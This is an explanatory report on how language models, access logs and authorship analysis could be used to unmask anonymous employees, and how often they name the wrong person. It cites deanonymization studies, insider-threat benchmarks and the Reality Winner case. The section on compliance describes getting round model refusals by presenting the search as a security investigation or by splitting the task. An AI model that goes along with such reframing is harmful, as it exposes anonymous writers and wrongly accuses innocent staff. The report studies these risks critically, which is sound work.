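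*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) was the first to show that a model could trace some of the scientists from their transcripts. One model picked out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. Another searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It rated its confidence "very high" for seven transcripts, and Li accepted six of those matches after reading the transcripts and the publications. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review, but the model had found earlier work by many of the same authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

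Finding a publication doesn't always identify the speaker. A thesis has one author, but a paper may have ten, any of whom might have given the interview.

Li reported the results to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues ran their own search on 33 of the scientists. The model produced 11 names, and the researchers rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted those identifications. They counted the other nine as correct, for a precision of 82%, but this is their own judgment because they had no confirmed identities to check against. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found six matches among the scientists, but they could not tell whether these were the same six that Li had found.

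Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later searched all 1,250 transcripts, including 1,000 from the general workforce. They accepted a name only if the model found the same person in at least three of four runs. Their main method initially gave a confident name for 72 transcripts, but only 42 of the names passed this test. A second method added one more, bringing the total to 43 (3.4% of the transcripts).

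A manager who ran such a search only once could not tell whether the model would give the same name again. Even a name it gave four times may be wrong, since a model can repeat a mistake. Three of the 43 matches were creative professionals, so the matches included at most 40 of the 1,000 ordinary workers, or 4%.

### The older method

Lermen and colleagues use as their baseline an older method from Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Netflix had published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. The paper showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings, and roughly when the subscriber gave them, could often find the rest of that person's record, because hardly any two people rate the same set of films.

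The method scores every record by how well it fits the known facts, and rare facts count for more. In the version that Lermen and colleagues adapted for job histories, each fact has a weight of

w = 1 / log(1 + c)

where c is the number of people who share it. Suppose that 20,000 people in the pool use the programming language Python and three once worked for a particular small shipping firm. The shipping firm then counts about seven times as much as Python. The similarity of two profiles is the total weight of the facts they share, divided by the total weight of the facts that appear in either.

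Narayanan and Shmatikov also made their method return nothing if no record matched closely enough. Netflix had released records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the person they were looking for would often be missing from the data.

Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix test with language models, using pools of 1,000 subscribers that always included the right one. They deliberately added errors to the known ratings and dates. With eight known ratings, the older method and the models all found the right record at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 found it 79% of the time, the older method 56–60% and Claude 4.5 53%. A model's main advantage on data already in columns is therefore that nobody has to write the matching rules.

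### Four stages for ordinary text

Lermen and colleagues also measured what the steps of their procedure for ordinary text (extract, search, reason and calibrate) contribute.

In their main experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The extraction step summarised both sides as short biographies. The search step turned the biographies into embeddings and kept the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. In the reasoning step, a cheap model chose one of the 100 or none, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked the chosen pair. To calibrate the results, they dropped every match that GPT-5.2 gave a confidence below a cut-off.

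A second experiment used the Reddit histories of 5,000 people. The researchers split each history into an earlier and a later part, left out a year of comments in between, and tried to match each earlier part to its later one. The pool contained 10,000 later parts, half of them from people outside the original 5,000. The search step kept 15 candidates for each earlier part, and the correct match was among them about 80% of the time.

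The table shows how many people each method correctly matched when its cut-off was set so that 90% or 99% of its matches were right.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | 99% precision | Reddit over time, 90% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
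| With reasoning and a tournament | – | – | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Embeddings work well for finding a shortlist of possible matches but poorly for deciding which match to trust. On LinkedIn profiles, reasoning doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99% precision.

The tournament is another way to calibrate. A model compares two proposed matches at a time and picks the more plausible one. After 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each, the procedure ranks all the matches and keeps those at the top. It requires thousands of accounts, so it would not help an employer with a single anonymous post.

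The cut-off also determines how many innocent people the method names. At 99% precision, it correctly matched about 445 of the 987 LinkedIn users and made four or five wrong matches. At 90% precision, it correctly matched about 90 more but made about 55 more mistakes. The researchers knew the correct matches, so they could work out which cut-off gave each level of precision, but an employer would have to guess.

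The procedure relies on what people write about and mostly ignores their style. An employee who keeps mentioning the same city, degree and former job would therefore gain little protection from disguising their style.

### How much two accounts must share

The third experiment tested how much the two accounts need to have in common. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 users who had discussed films both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They reduced each user's comments to a list of film reviews, with ratings that a model estimated from the wording, and tried to match the reviews from the largest forum to those from the smaller ones.

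This was much harder than matching LinkedIn profiles. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, where the older method matched no users. Almost half of the users had discussed only one film in both places.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
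| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The researchers left out users who hadn't discussed any of the same films in both places, since the method would have had nothing to compare. Recall would therefore be lower across all users who discuss films in both places.

### Larger pools and missing authors

A larger pool reduced recall surprisingly slowly. With 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, the method matched 68% of the LinkedIn users at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it still matched 55%. The researchers fitted a line to these results:

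recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the candidate pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points. At that rate, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates, although nobody has tested that.

The formula gives 74% for a staff list of 500, but this is probably too optimistic. 500 random Hacker News users live in different cities and work in different industries, whereas employees share an employer, an industry and often a city, so those facts cannot distinguish one employee from another.

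An earlier study shows that testing against a pool of random strangers can be misleading. Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, matched Twitter accounts to Facebook accounts by name, photo, location and friends. On a random sample, their software found over 90% of the matches at 95% precision. When they compared each Twitter account with about 320 Facebook accounts that had similar names, to simulate a search of all of Facebook, the share of matches found fell to 19%. An anonymous poster hides most of what this software used, so the figures don't apply directly. But colleagues often have similar careers, so tests against random strangers may also overstate how well software can tell an anonymous poster from their colleagues.

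Precision also depends on how often the author is in the pool. Lermen and colleagues estimate 9% recall at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match, but the test included 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to support that estimate.

The estimate is more informative for an employer than for someone searching the whole internet. If one account in ten on a review site belonged to a person on the staff list, roughly 85% of the names would be right, even at the highest false-alarm rate compatible with no errors in 5,000 accounts (about 6 in 10,000). The method would still miss 91% of the employees who had posted there.

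### Whether the error rates carry over

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had chosen to link their accounts, so they were unlikely to be hiding their identity. Readers of an online summary by Lermen and colleagues raised the same objection, and one considered the redacted interviews the closest thing to a proper test. Goga and colleagues found that people who link their accounts also fill in more of their profiles. Among Twitter users who had listed their other accounts publicly, 96% had a profile photo, compared with 69% of a more representative group.

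Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for real anonymous accounts than in their experiments. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an average person than about the people they tested.

Even if that is true, precision would not stay the same for more careful people. The web-searching model correctly named 67 of every 100 Hacker News users and misnamed about seven. If it correctly named only ten of every 100 more careful people and still misnamed seven, its precision would fall from 90% to 59%.

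Wen and Li's results show this. They had a model write 822 invented interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, so they knew each person's identity. They then asked other models, most with web search, to identify the people.

| | Professors | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Right names given with high confidence, per 100 interviews | 51 | 6 |
| Wrong names given with high confidence, per 100 interviews | 6 | 6–7 |
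| Precision | 90% | 48% |

The second row follows from the other two. The models made confident mistakes about equally often in both groups, as Lermen and colleagues would predict. But their confident answers were right nine times out of ten for professors and only about half the time for actors.

The rate of wrong guesses varied more in the web-search tests by Lermen and colleagues. It was 3% for Reddit users who wanted comments on their CVs, 7% for Hacker News users and 20% for Reddit users in academic forums. The two Reddit groups were small, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

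Removing identifiers could bias the results in either direction. A careless poster might be easier to identify because they left in a username that the researchers would have deleted, while a careful one would be harder to identify because they also left out the university and colleagues' names that the researchers kept. Lermen and colleagues think their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts.

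Masking names helped little here too. Wen and Li ran a standard masking tool on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%.

The models may also have made some of the matches from memory of their training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but not on LinkedIn. They point out that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. In the tests by Wen and Li, three models could identify 15–28% of the people without web search, while the best results with search were 47–48%. An employee with no public record would be harder to identify, whether from memory or by search.

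### When the investigator insists on a name

The precision figures also apply only if the investigator accepts "no name" as an answer, which a manager under pressure to find the author may not do. If the model had to name someone in every case and all the extra names were wrong, precision would fall from 90% to 67% for the Hacker News users, from 82% to 27% for the scientists, and from 90% to 25% for the people who wanted comments on their CVs. It would fall most for the last group because the model had abstained for 26 of its 36 members.

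These are worst cases, because some of the extra names would be right. But evidence from Wen and Li suggests that weak guesses are usually wrong. Among the six strongest setups with web search, 89–97% of the high-confidence names were correct, but only 18–45% of all names were, partly because models could offer several candidates for one interview. An investigator who checked every name would still be looking mostly at people who were wrongly named.

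The right confidence cut-off differed between models here too. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, names with "very high" confidence were correct 97% of the time, compared with 44% for names with "high" confidence.

### An employee with an outside account

These results apply best to someone who has posted for years under one nickname. Suppose a planner at the company with the depot has written 400 comments on a public forum. The comments mention a geology degree, an earlier job at a port, a narrowboat and, lately, an employer that hides its plans from staff. The planner's LinkedIn profile lists the degree and the port job, and perhaps nobody else among 500 colleagues has both.

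The company could give the account to a model and ask who wrote it, or start with a suspect's career history and look for an account that fits, as in the LinkedIn experiment. It has its employees' CVs, so it would not need LinkedIn. Newer models would probably do better than the ones in the February 2026 study. Using web search on the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released 15 months later, identified 95%.

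Models can match an anonymous record to a named person even when nobody asks them to. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small invented tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. They asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of every 20 cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 5. A personnel manager who uploads anonymous survey answers and a staff table to find out why morale is low might therefore also receive the name of someone who answered. The tables had only ten rows each, so larger ones may give different results.

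Little of this applies to a single short post. In the experiment that split Reddit users' histories in time, each user had written at least 100 comments in each part. A site that shows only one review by each person provides no history to summarise. The closest result is for people who had discussed just one film in both places, of whom the method matched 3.1% at 90% precision.

Ordinary text often contains too few clues to identify its writer, even when there is more of it. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, chose the 30 that seemed most revealing and removed direct identifiers. A model with web search identified one person. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group.

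The 57-word post about the depot has almost nothing in common with a LinkedIn profile, which would not normally mention a signed lease or a child's new school. The company's records of who attended Tuesday's meeting and who opened the lease overlap with the post much more.

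## Access logs and reported use by employers

Even if the forum kept no record of the account behind the depot post, the company could use its other records to narrow down who wrote it, without considering how anyone writes. If 60 of its 500 employees had permission to open the lease, 11 of those opened it before the post appeared, and two of the 11 were logged in to company systems when it appeared, the company would have narrowed the list from 500 people to two.

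Timing is the weakest of these clues. If 12% of staff are usually logged in at that hour, there is a 75% chance (1 − 0.88<sup>11</sup>) that at least one of 11 innocent readers would be logged in too. If only 1% of staff are usually logged in, the chance falls to 10%, so a match at three in the morning is better evidence than one at nine in the evening.

A company can do all this without a language model once it knows which file to check. Finding the file can be hard, because the post says only "the lease" and the company may store millions of documents. A model can search for files and messages that make the same claims in different words, such as a scan titled "Unit 7, executed copy" or a chat message saying that the landlord has countersigned. The access logs then show who opened each one. The model could also look for people who had read about all three moves, which would take a person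 much longer.

A language model may misidentify the document that an anonymous writer used as a source. For example, if the text mentions a signed lease, the model may select the lease itself, even though the writer read about it only in the minutes of a board meeting. In that case, nobody who opened the lease wrote the text.

### Tests on simulated logs

The closest research is on insider-threat detection, which means searching activity logs for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave. The comparison is imperfect because these systems look for unusual behaviour, and someone who writes an anonymous complaint may have done nothing unusual before posting it.

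Companies rarely share their logs, so most researchers use CERT, a set of simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers logins, emails, web visits and file use at invented companies, where a few employees are scripted to steal data or sabotage systems.

*Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divided the work between several copies of GPT-3.5. One listed the checks to make, another wrote small programs to carry them out, and two more ran the programs and debated the conclusion. On two versions of CERT, the system had a precision of 94% and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the harmless cases. Without this structure, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 63–66% and wrongly flagged 26–34% of them.

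The 94% precision depends on how many of the test cases were malicious. The system detected 95.8% of malicious cases in one version of the CERT dataset and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, these rates give a precision of 94.3% only if about 39% of the test cases were malicious, whereas about one log entry in 4,500 is malicious in the full dataset.

The same calculation for *Insight-LLM* (2025), which reported 95–96% precision on CERT, implies that at least half of its test cases were malicious.

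Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used a more realistic mix, in which only four of 385 synthetic log messages showed signs of a threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o found all four in each of three runs, but Sonnet also flagged 35 to 42 harmless messages and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174.

| Test | Malicious cases | Precision | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of cases were malicious |
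|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, CERT 4.2 | about 39% | 94% | 4% | 21% |
| *Insight-LLM*, CERT 4.2 | about 56% | 96% | 5% | 17% |
| Gelman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Gelman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 45% | 2% |

If only 1% of cases were malicious, about four out of five cases flagged by the systems with 94% and 96% precision would be false alarms. When exactly one employee in 500 wrote a post, the share is 0.2%, so the proportion of false alarms would be even higher.

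The models also flagged harmless messages. In a control set of 385, Sonnet flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177. An employer that searched the wrong logs would therefore still have found many people to suspect.

Combining several kinds of record can reduce false alarms. The full system in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) raised about six false alarms a day on CERT data, compared with 80 for another configuration. It found 81% of the insiders' accounts, and 58% of the accounts it flagged belonged to insiders. The simulated data also raises that precision, because insiders make up 5–7% of CERT's simulated employees in the versions Song and colleagues used.

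### Flags that depend on who the employee is

A detector can also flag people for being unusual rather than for doing anything wrong. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied language models trained on written records of ordinary working days. The models score each new day by how badly they predict its record:

score = average of −ln(p) over the words in the record

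Here p is the model's predicted probability for each word. A word with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The records contain each worker's activity, place in the organisation and simulated personality scores, so someone with a rare job could get a high score on an ordinary day.

Angdembay compared days on which insiders misused their access with the same people's normal days. The day of misuse had the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to 85% when the score counted only the activity. The rest of the record still had some influence, because identical activity was harder for the model to predict when Angdembay attached another worker's profile to it.

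The explanations for the flags were also unreliable. Researchers try to explain such a model by finding internal patterns that are more active on days of misuse. When Angdembay removed five of these patterns, the model's predictions of what people did got worse, but no more on days of misuse than on normal days. Angdembay writes that an alert "is not evidence of misconduct."

### Blaming the owner of a hijacked account

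CERT contains no workplace chat and few of the login records that a modern company keeps. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated 51 days of Slack messages, emails, logins, phone-call records and file transfers at a company, and tested ten newer models on these records. In the period before any insider misbehaved, eight of the models each wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees, Llama 4 Maverick flagged three, and Llama 3.3 flagged 39.

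In one scenario, an insider called Jax tricks a colleague, Chris, over the phone and takes over his account. Seventeen minutes after the call, someone logs in as Chris from an unfamiliar device on a home network, while Chris's usual sessions at the office continue. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris. The other eight judged him suspicious or a likely threat.

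The models were given the evidence that would have cleared Chris, but most of them treated the strange login under Chris's name as evidence against Chris. An employer that traced an anonymous post to someone's account could make the same mistake.

Another simulated employee, Tasha, resembles an internal critic. She writes passive-aggressive Slack messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' work tickets, but she never sends data outside the company. The benchmark classes her as a "disgruntled" insider. All ten models rated her suspicious or a likely threat, and Flynt's scoring counted those answers as correct. An employer could use a system like this to look for unhappy staff, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

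All of these insiders follow scripts, so the results may not carry over to real workplaces. They may not carry over to other simulations either. Flynt cites Chimera, a newer set of simulated logs, on which existing methods averaged 0.83 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.99 on CERT. Song and colleagues ran their system for five days on 21 computers in daily use and detected all four kinds of attack that testers staged, but they gave no false-alarm rate for that trial.

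### The Reality Winner case

Investigators were identifying people from access logs long before language models could help. In May 2017 an online news outlet showed a US intelligence agency a copy of a classified report that someone had mailed to it. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an affidavit by the FBI agent on the case, describes how the intelligence agency looked for the sender. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. An audit showed that six people had printed it, and a check of their desk computers showed that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet.

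The email contact was weaker evidence than it sounds. Five weeks before the date of the leaked report, Winner apparently asked the outlet for transcripts of a podcast, and the outlet replied to confirm a subscription (Garrick, 2017, *Application for a Search Warrant*).

Suppose that each of the six was equally likely to be the source, that 30% of people who leak to an outlet have emailed it from work, and that 2% of other employees have. The odds that the one person with email contact was the source are then 0.3 × 0.98 to 5 × 0.7 × 0.02, or about 4 to 1, which leaves a 19% chance that one of the other five sent the report.

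Other evidence made the case much stronger. Four days after the date of the report, Winner searched the agency's classified system for terms that led her to it, and printed it the same day. She printed no other intelligence report that month, and this one was unrelated to her job. A reporter from the outlet had also asked another government contractor to check whether the documents were real, and mentioned that they were postmarked in Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. When Garrick interviewed her on 3 June, she admitted printing the report and mailing it to the outlet.

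The list of six helped only because the leaker had printed the report. If the leaker had photographed a screen instead, all six people in the print log might have been innocent. The agency had reason to check that log because of the creases, but a plain-text forum post contains no comparable evidence of how its writer got the information.

### Recovering addresses from a public forum

Even outsiders can sometimes recover records that a website meant to hide. In *Anonymity and Identity Online*, Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024) studied Economics Job Market Rumors, a forum where economists post anonymously. The site gave each poster a four-character username for each topic, calculated from the topic and the poster's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The researchers worked out the formula and tried it on every possible address.

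There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses but only 65,536 possible usernames, so roughly 65,536 addresses fit any one post. If an investigator knew that two posts on different topics came from the same address, only about one wrong address would fit both by chance. With three posts, the expected number of wrong addresses falls to 0.00002.

Because Ederer and colleagues did not know which posts came from the same address, they looked for addresses that matched far more posts within a short period than would be expected by chance. They found 47,630 addresses, which accounted for 66.1% of the roughly 7 million posts on the site. The forum changed its formula the day after they released a summary of the paper, but this did not protect the older posts.

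The researchers stress that "IP addresses are not people." Many people can share an address, and one person can use several. About 15% of the posts came from university networks, which may identify the university but not the economist who wrote the post. Similarly, a post from an office network could have come from anyone in the building, unless the employer also keeps records that distinguish between devices.

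### The report about OpenAI

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI uses a language model to look for employees who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, security staff give the model a news article about the company's internal affairs. The model has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. A summary of the original story, by Stephanie Palazzolo, adds that the system compares articles with access logs.

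The evidence for this is thin. The Information relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone in this way. The Decoder's article doesn't include a response from the company or say how often the system suggests an innocent person. It notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal data-analysis agent that can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs, and suggests that such an agent could do this work. This makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it.

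The report concerns leaks to journalists, not complaints on an internal forum, but the same system could search for the source of either. The source of a news article is in some ways harder to identify, because the journalist's wording hides the source's style and a single article may combine information from several people. If the company looked for one employee with access to everything in the article, it might exclude every real source.

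Other employers have many of the same records. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) describes today's workplace as "more heavily documented" than many organisations assume when they give up on finding a source. AI tools add to these records. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, explains that Microsoft's compliance software can keep employees' prompts to its Copilot assistant, and the answers, in a hidden folder in their own mailboxes. An employee who asked Copilot to disguise the style of an anonymous post could leave a draft of it under their own name.

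Illingworth also wrote in September 2026 that no employer had been shown to have disciplined anyone over what they typed into a workplace AI tool. An employer that did so would have little reason to publicise it.

### How logs mislead

An access log shows which accounts opened a file, which is not the same as which people know what is in it. Suppose the 11 accounts that opened the lease have the following history:

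- Two belong to people who have never looked at the lease. A backup program opened every file in the folder under their names.
- Three receptionists share one account, and all of them have seen the lease.
- A property manager emailed a copy to six colleagues.
- A director showed it on a screen in a meeting with eight others.

Twenty-five people have seen the lease: eight with their own accounts in the log, the three receptionists, the six who received the email and the eight from the meeting. If each is equally likely to have written the post, the chance that the author used one of the accounts in the log is 44% (11 out of 25), well below the 70% assumed in the earlier example of a 12-person pool. The true chance is lower, because any of the 25 could have told a friend who then wrote the post.

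More records would help the company find some of these people. The email system would show who received the copy, and a calendar might show who was invited to the meeting. But a screenshot taken on a personal phone leaves no trace in company systems, and neither does a conversation in the car park. The company may also have deleted older logs or never recorded who opened files on a particular drive. An investigator who searches only the surviving records will tend to suspect the people whose activity the company records most thoroughly.

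Shared accounts cause both false matches and missed matches. The ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, notes in a guide to online anonymity that several people can operate one account and one person can operate several. An assistant who manages a director's mailbox may open dozens of files under the director's name, so if the assistant wrote the post, the log would point to the director.

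Timestamps can also be misread. Many systems record times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British time in summer. An investigator who missed this could conclude that someone opened the lease an hour before the post appeared, when they opened it just as the post went up. Software faults can also make records wrong, which has led to serious injustice.

Most people listed in even an accurate access log are innocent. A model searching their records may find that one of them was online late at night, had complained about the move in a chat, or had recently updated a CV. An innocent person could have done any of these things, and the more records the model searches, the more likely it is to find something that looks suspicious about somebody.

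### Whether models comply

How often a model refuses to identify an anonymous writer depends heavily on how someone uses it. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) when they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When they used it through the API, which developers use to connect a model to their own software, it gave no answer for 14 (1%). Anthropic's systems blocked three of those 14, and the model refused the other 11.

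Almost all of the study's results come from the API, where Fable and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but still on fewer than 2% of all texts. If one product refused, an employer could try another or connect the same model to its own software.

Fable often gave no name for reasons that had little to do with protecting the writer. It sometimes described the author as "anonymous", usually on the grounds that the evidence was insufficient. Only 50 of its 162 refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. A stronger model or a longer text could produce names in some of the other 112 cases.

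These requests openly asked who wrote a text. An employer could instead present the search as a security investigation, as Flynt did. All ten models in that test, including three versions of Claude, judged individual employees by name, and all ten rated Tasha suspicious or a likely threat. An employer could also ask only which internal files match the claims in a post, then look up for itself who had read them. The model would have little reason to refuse, because the request would not show that the employer was trying to identify someone.

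## What makes models name the wrong person

A model that agrees to look for the author of the depot post may name the wrong employee. Suppose a warehouse supervisor wrote the post, but a property manager sends nearly all of the company's emails about leases. A model that compares the post with signed emails could pick the property manager because the subject matches, even if the style doesn't.

### Subject mistaken for style

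GPT-4 Turbo named the wrong person in 30% of trials in the *Guardian* test by Wen and colleagues, which deliberately made topic a misleading clue. Embeddings can also learn to rely on topic, because most people keep returning to the same subjects.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a remedy from an earlier paper, *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, for models that treat a shared subject as evidence of a shared author. The researchers trained an embedding on Reddit posts by contrasting each text with one by a different author from the same conversation. The resulting embedding depends less on content, but it is worse at finding people. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) compared it with four others on 111,396 Reddit users. This embedding ranked the right author in the top eight in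 8% of searches, compared with 82% for LUAR, an embedding trained to recognise Reddit authors. Part of LUAR's lead may come from subject matter, although the two embeddings were also trained on different data.

Tests meant to stop models from using topic to identify writers may not fully do so. For example, articles filed under "politics" and "society" may both discuss immigration. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) measured the similarity between topics in a dataset instead of going by their labels, which exposed models that had relied on topic.

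*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) tested authorship verification on a German fan fiction site whose members also write reviews and chat in a forum. Two texts by the same author always came from different threads or concerned different stories. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 fine-tuned for the task, reached an F1 score of up to 0.77 when the two texts were of different kinds.

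F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. Half of the pairs had the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. If Gemma missed same-author pairs as often as it wrongly matched different-author pairs, a score of 0.77 would mean that it got 23% of each kind wrong. At that rate, comparing an anonymous text with writing from each person on a staff list of 500 would wrongly match about 115 people.

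Writing habits also change with time. Kiefer and colleagues found that F1 fell by as much as 0.21 when the texts being compared were written up to ten years apart rather than less than a year apart. An employer that compares a new post with a long-serving employee's old emails may therefore miss that the employee wrote it and find a colleague's writing more similar.

### Well-known writers and typical writers

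Without writing samples, a model can name only people it has learned about. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) gave three small open models 400-word passages from ten classic books and asked who wrote them. Mixtral 8x7B, the most accurate, named the right author for all 162 passages by Jane Austen and all 162 by Charles Dickens. For *The Adventures of Roderick Random*, by the eighteenth-century novelist Tobias Smollett, it named Smollett for 17 passages, nobody for 4 and somebody else for 141.

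The number of wrong names also depends on how often a model gives no name instead of guessing. On another Smollett novel, Gemma never named Smollett, but it gave no name for 121 passages and a wrong name for 41. Mixtral gave 134 wrong names for the same book.

Each Smollett novel had about twice as many downloads as Dickens's *Great Expectations*, so popularity with readers doesn't explain the failures. Adewumi and colleagues didn't determine the cause. They also didn't count which writers the models named instead, but they printed one answer that credits Jonathan Swift, who wrote none of the ten books.

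*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on quotations of 5 to 30 words. In a set of quotations from 2,968 people, GPT-5.1 named the right person 26.7% of the time and nobody about 13% of the time, so it named the wrong person about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose with fame, measured by the number of Google results. Even among equally famous people, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women.

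Berman and colleagues suggest that a model unable to recall a quotation may reason that it sounds like something a certain person would say. Wrong answers would then tend to name well-known people, but the researchers didn't analyse whom the wrong answers named. The closest evidence is still Piper's test, in which Claude attributed messages by her less-published friends to her and others in her circle.

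When a model does have writing samples, it can wrongly name people who aren't famous. Hicke and Mimno (2023), in *T5 meets Tybalt*, trained a language model to recognise English playwrights from around Shakespeare's time. When the model was wrong, it named Heywood and Shirley disproportionately often, whoever the real author was. Playwrights with more plays in the data tended to be wrongly named more often (a correlation of 0.86). Heywood, who was wrongly named most often, also had the second-least distinctive writing by the researchers' measure. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, found the same pattern in novels, where one of the writers named too often, George Gissing, was among the least famous tested. In a company, the equivalent might be someone who sends many ordinary emails.

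Alipoormolabashi and colleagues measured how often each Reddit user in a pool ranked in the top ten for someone else's writing. If chance alone decided the rankings, this would happen to each user two or three times in 25,000 searches. With one general-purpose embedding, it happened to 1,599 users more than five times as often as expected, and the highest rate was 39 times the expected one. Even with LUAR, the most accurate of the five embeddings, it happened to one user almost ten times as often as expected.

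The people most at risk of being wrongly named had embeddings close to the pool's average. Their writing is fairly similar to everyone else's, so they rank high in many searches. They also tended to rank lower for their own texts than other writers did for theirs, which made them harder to identify correctly.

Suppose a company runs 100 searches on a staff of 500 and looks at the top ten names each time. The average employee appears on two of these lists. Someone with ten times the average risk of being listed appears on 20, and a manager could easily mistake that for evidence that this person habitually complains.

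### Shared jargon and second languages

None of the experiments described so far measured how much shared workplace jargon increases the rate of wrong names. All the candidates in the Enron tests came from one company, but there was no comparison group of strangers.

Song lyrics offer a rough parallel, since writers in one genre draw on the same stock phrases. *A Comparative Study of LLM Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Cross-genre Authorship Attribution* (2025) argues that generic language makes it hard to tell who wrote some Chinese lyrics. In one of its tests, recall was 100% and precision 41%, as expected from a model that always answers "same author". An employer who used such a model to trace an anonymous post would get a match for every employee.

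The evidence on second-language writing is better, but it comes from older stylometric software. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested 411 members of a language-learning forum on Reddit, 250 of whom were not native speakers of English. Accuracy was about 85% with four candidate authors and just under 70% with 16. The mix of native and non-native speakers among the candidates made almost no difference, even when all the non-native speakers had the same first language. Most of the non-native speakers reported good English, so the result may not hold for less fluent writers.

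When the true author was missing from the list, the software tended to name people of the same background, age or gender as the author, whether the text was unusual or in the author's usual style. The reports on the language-model experiments described so far do not give separate error rates for second-language writers.

### Asking for a best guess

The wording of a prompt can by itself lead a model to name the wrong person. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same 1,000 texts with two prompts. One asked only who wrote the text. The other, used in their main tests, also asked for a list of clues and told the model to give its best answer even when unsure.

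| Texts | Prompt | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Reddit comments | Simple question | 157 | 139 | 204 |
| 500 Reddit comments | Best answer even when unsure | 181 | 299 | 20 |
| 500 journal reviews | Simple question | 128 | 166 | 206 |
| 500 journal reviews | Best answer even when unsure | 134 | 308 | 58 |

Pressing for an answer added 24 correct names and 160 incorrect ones on Reddit, and 6 correct names and 142 incorrect ones on the reviews. These samples had an unusually large share of writers Fable had information about. Among ordinary employees, the extra names would probably be wrong even more often.

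### Different answers to the same question

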